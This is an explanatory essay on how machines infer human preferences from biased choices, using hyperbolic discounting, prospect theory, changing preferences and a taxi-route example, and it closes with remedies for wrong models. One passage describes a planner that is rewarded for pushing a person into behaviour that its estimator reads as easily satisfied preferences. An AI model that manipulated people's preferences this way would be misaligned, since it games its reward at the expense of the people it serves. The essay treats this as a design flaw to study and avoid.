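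They then recorded ten people playing a Moon-landing game in which the machine had to infer where the landing pad was. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so their flights suggested the wrong location. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled behaviour and mixed it with a model of a near-perfect pilot. The machine's estimate improved as the share of human behaviour in the mixture increased. This is encouraging, but each increase moved the model directly towards how the players actually behaved. A designer who doesn't know how people actually behave may correct one bias and introduce another.

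### False beliefs, temptation and learning

Random slips can cancel out over many observations, but a persistent bias skews every observation in the same direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model that perfectly predicts when she will next smoke may still be wrong about what she values.

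"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" widened the type to cover beliefs and temptation as well as wants. It modeled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. At k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both dates are 30 days later, the values are 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110. When the day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A *naive* person doesn't expect this change, while a *sophisticated* person expects it and may go out of her way to avoid temptation.

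In the main example, a program is given data on three occasions when a person chose where to eat. She goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids a doughnut shop. A standard model infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The wider model explains the detour as an effort to avoid temptation and gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

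The probability of 0.59 is modest, and 54 per cent of 50 people isn't clearly different from an even split. Nobody knew what the imaginary diner wanted, so the comparison shows only that the program reasons somewhat as people do. The method also assumes that her real preference is the one she has when discounting is left out. Someone who thinks the pleasure of the moment should count could object to a machine that keeps steering her to the café.

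False beliefs make the same record harder to interpret. If a noodle shop on the longer way was closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing this and settled for the café. The trip is evidence that she values noodles highly if she probably thought the shop was open, but otherwise it is no evidence of how much she likes them. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the trip, they too offered false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

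*Human irrationality* (2021) measured what happens when a machine ignores such biases. Simulated people chose in various biased ways, and the program inferred their rewards either with the correct model of the bias or by always assuming Boltzmann choice with β = 10. With the correct model, some biases even made the rewards easier to infer. The harm from assuming the wrong model was far larger than the differences between the biases. In one grid, a short-sighted person looked at most four steps ahead and went to the only reward she could see. The program treated this as evidence that she had considered a distant reward and rejected it.

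A person who is still learning is biased in a way that should fade. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) models someone whose choices improve over time, and proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and impossibility results for others. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), a program observed a simulated learner choosing among four options for 2,000 rounds, with a wrong assumption about how uncertain she initially was about one of them. The program's errors were largest early on and generally shrank as her experience came to outweigh her starting beliefs. If we observe only a new commuter's first few trips, we see her choices when they are the least reliable guide to her preferences.

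### People who weigh risk in other ways

A machine may assume that people care only about average outcomes. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* with a robot arm that helped people stack cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. In the laboratory study, ten people had an incentive to earn as many points as possible, yet they built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials.

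Boltzmann choice on average points can't explain this at any positive β, because it always makes the unstable tower the more likely choice. The best fit is β = 0, which treats people as choosing at random, so a clear preference for safety looks like carelessness. A robot that used this model reached for cups the person wanted and had to change its plan. People finished the tower faster with a robot that used prospect theory, and that robot got in the way less.

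Kwon and colleagues found the same weakness in a survey of 30 people about driving. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while hurrying to return a hired car. They would be fined $500 if they drove on and the light turned red, and charged for lateness if they stopped. When the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, driving on was better on average, but most people stopped. The prospect-theory model predicted these choices much better than the other model. The two models did equally well when the chance was 95 per cent and stopping was better on average. People chose the best option in 93 per cent of trials where it was much better on average, so the choice of model matters most when the options are close.

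The taxi's risk-adjusted cost could account for the cups, since a very small penalty for variance is enough to make the stable tower better. But prospect theory also judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which no value of θ can reproduce. With the theory's usual settings, a passenger who expects a 35-minute journey prefers route A, but on a day when she counts anything under 45 minutes as a gain, she prefers route B, even though the routes and her attitudes are the same. Her choices will look inconsistent to a car that considers only θ, and since each choice of A is stronger evidence than three choices of B, the car will probably conclude that she is tolerant.

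A machine can learn its partner's attitude to risk instead of assuming one. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) built a program that reasons about a partner who distorts risk in unknown ways and adapts to those distortions. In simulations, it coordinated better than a program that assumed a rational partner.

The same two researchers tested what happens when such a program gets its partner's attitude wrong. In their experiment, reported in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), 38 people each played seven games, pursuing a target together with a robot. In half of the conditions, cautious or bold people played with a robot trained for partners like them, and in the other half they played with one trained for the opposite kind. A mismatched robot lowered the team's rewards and number of completed tasks, and people trusted it less as the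 games went on. With a mismatched robot, teams with cautious people took more risks than with a matched one, and teams with bold people took fewer.

The researchers made people cautious by telling them that penalties were likely and large, and bold by telling them that penalties were unlikely and small. This changes players' beliefs about the odds, so the experiment is at least partly about false beliefs. It still shows that a specific but wrong model of someone can hurt cooperation, whatever causes her behaviour.

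### People who change

A model that assumes a person's type is fixed gives old observations the same weight as new ones. Suppose the tolerant passenger becomes cautious after the car has observed ten trips, because she has started a job with strict hours. Those ten trips have built up about 31 nats of evidence in favour of θ = 0.01, and each later trip removes only about 1.3. The car needs about 23 more trips before it takes B. If the observation window closes after 20 trips in all, the car will keep acting on her old preferences.

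One solution is to let the person's type change in the model. If the car assumes a 1 per cent chance of a switch between the two types before each trip, its odds at the start of a trip can never exceed 99 to 1, and three Bs in a row are enough to change its route. But under the same assumption, the probability that she has changed grows with every trip after the observation window closes, so a car that was certain she was tolerant will switch to B on about the 21st trip without any new evidence. That switch is right if people do change that often, but a serious mistake if they don't.

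A machine can also change the person's preferences. If a car takes her along the unpredictable route for a year, she may get used to it, and a second observation window would seem to confirm the car's first estimate. The discussion under *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* describes a design that encourages this. A separate estimator interprets the person's behaviour by a fixed rule and determines the reward for a capable planner. The planner's best strategy is to push her into behaviour that the estimator interprets as a sign of easily satisfied preferences. A single system that learns and plans inside one model of the game has no such incentive, but it still assumes that her preferences stay fixed, so it could change them by accident.

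### When she can't compare the options

Choice models usually assume that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers people who sometimes find two options neither better, worse, nor equally good. People who rate chatbot answers, for example, often have to pick one of two even when they can't compare them. If they pick at random, they may choose differently the next time they see the same pair. The paper proves that someone who can't compare some options looks irrational to a machine that assumes she can compare them all.

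Suppose route A passes her mother's old house, route B runs along the sea, and she can't rank them, so she tosses a coin. The car that allows only two types sees her take A on half of her trips and quickly becomes certain that she is tolerant of risk. A car that allows every θ concludes that she is indifferent, with θ = 1/60. Both cars will then choose among other routes using a number that has nothing to do with her feelings about risk.

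A small improvement to one route can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the routes. If route A becomes a minute faster, an indifferent passenger with β = 0.5 should take it on 62 per cent of trips, but someone who can't compare the routes may keep tossing a coin. A machine that only watches has to wait for such a change, but one that can ask questions could allow "I can't compare these" as an answer.

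### What a designer can do

There are several remedies for a list that lacks the true type. The table applies them to the passenger with θ = 0.02, after a typical record of 8 As and 12 Bs. With plain updating on the two types, the car assigns θ = 0.01 a probability of almost 1.

| Remedy | Result | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Add θ = 0.02 to the list | 99% probability for θ = 0.02 | B |
| Add a catch-all type | 77% probability that no listed type fits | Depends on the fallback |
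| Count each choice as a tenth of a choice | 90% probability for θ = 0.01 | A |
| Check predictions against the record | Type 0.01 would take A this rarely 0.2% of the time | None; a warning |
| Keep every type above 20% | 80% probability for θ = 0.01 | B |

Adding types works best when the designer knows what is missing. For a single number such as θ, a fine grid of values is an easy precaution. But each further bias is one more thing to learn from the same short record. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit their richer model, mistaking chance patterns in the record for lasting traits.

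The catch-all type in the table takes A with an unknown probability, with all values equally likely at the start. Its own prior probability is 5 per cent, which rises whenever the listed types predict badly. With 11 As in 30 trips, it exceeds 99 per cent. The catch-all doesn't specify what the passenger wants, so the car can't use it to score a route. When its probability is high, the car should keep watching, ask her, or fall back on a safe default.

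*Tempered* updating counts each choice as a fraction of a choice by raising its probability to a power below 1. The car becomes certain more slowly, but the evidence still favours the same type, so a long enough record still leads the car to the wrong one. Tempering also slows learning about passengers whom the model describes correctly. If each choice counts as a tenth of a choice, the car needs about five trips on average, instead of one, before it favours A for a truly tolerant passenger.

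Checking predictions takes little work, and new choices make a fairer test than the ones that shaped the posterior. In this example the failure is obvious, since type 0.01 should have taken A about 15 times in 20. The test misses other errors. The careless passenger with θ = 0.05 and β = 0.1 behaves on these two routes exactly like one with θ = 0.023 and β = 0.5, so a car with the wrong estimate predicts her choices between them as well as a car with the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a model that misdescribes how a person chooses still implies a definite reward function, which may not be hers.

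Finally, a designer can stop the machine from becoming too sure. The paper on incomplete preferences proves that a robot will stay under the control of an imperfectly rational person only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. In the two-phase problem, nobody can take over after the observation window closes, so this uncertainty matters only if it changes the route the machine chooses. In the taxi example, setting a minimum probability for each type changes the car's choice only if the minimum is above 1/6, because the average then favours B. A minimum of 20 per cent makes observation useless, because the car takes B for every passenger, including those who have shown a hundred times that they prefer A.
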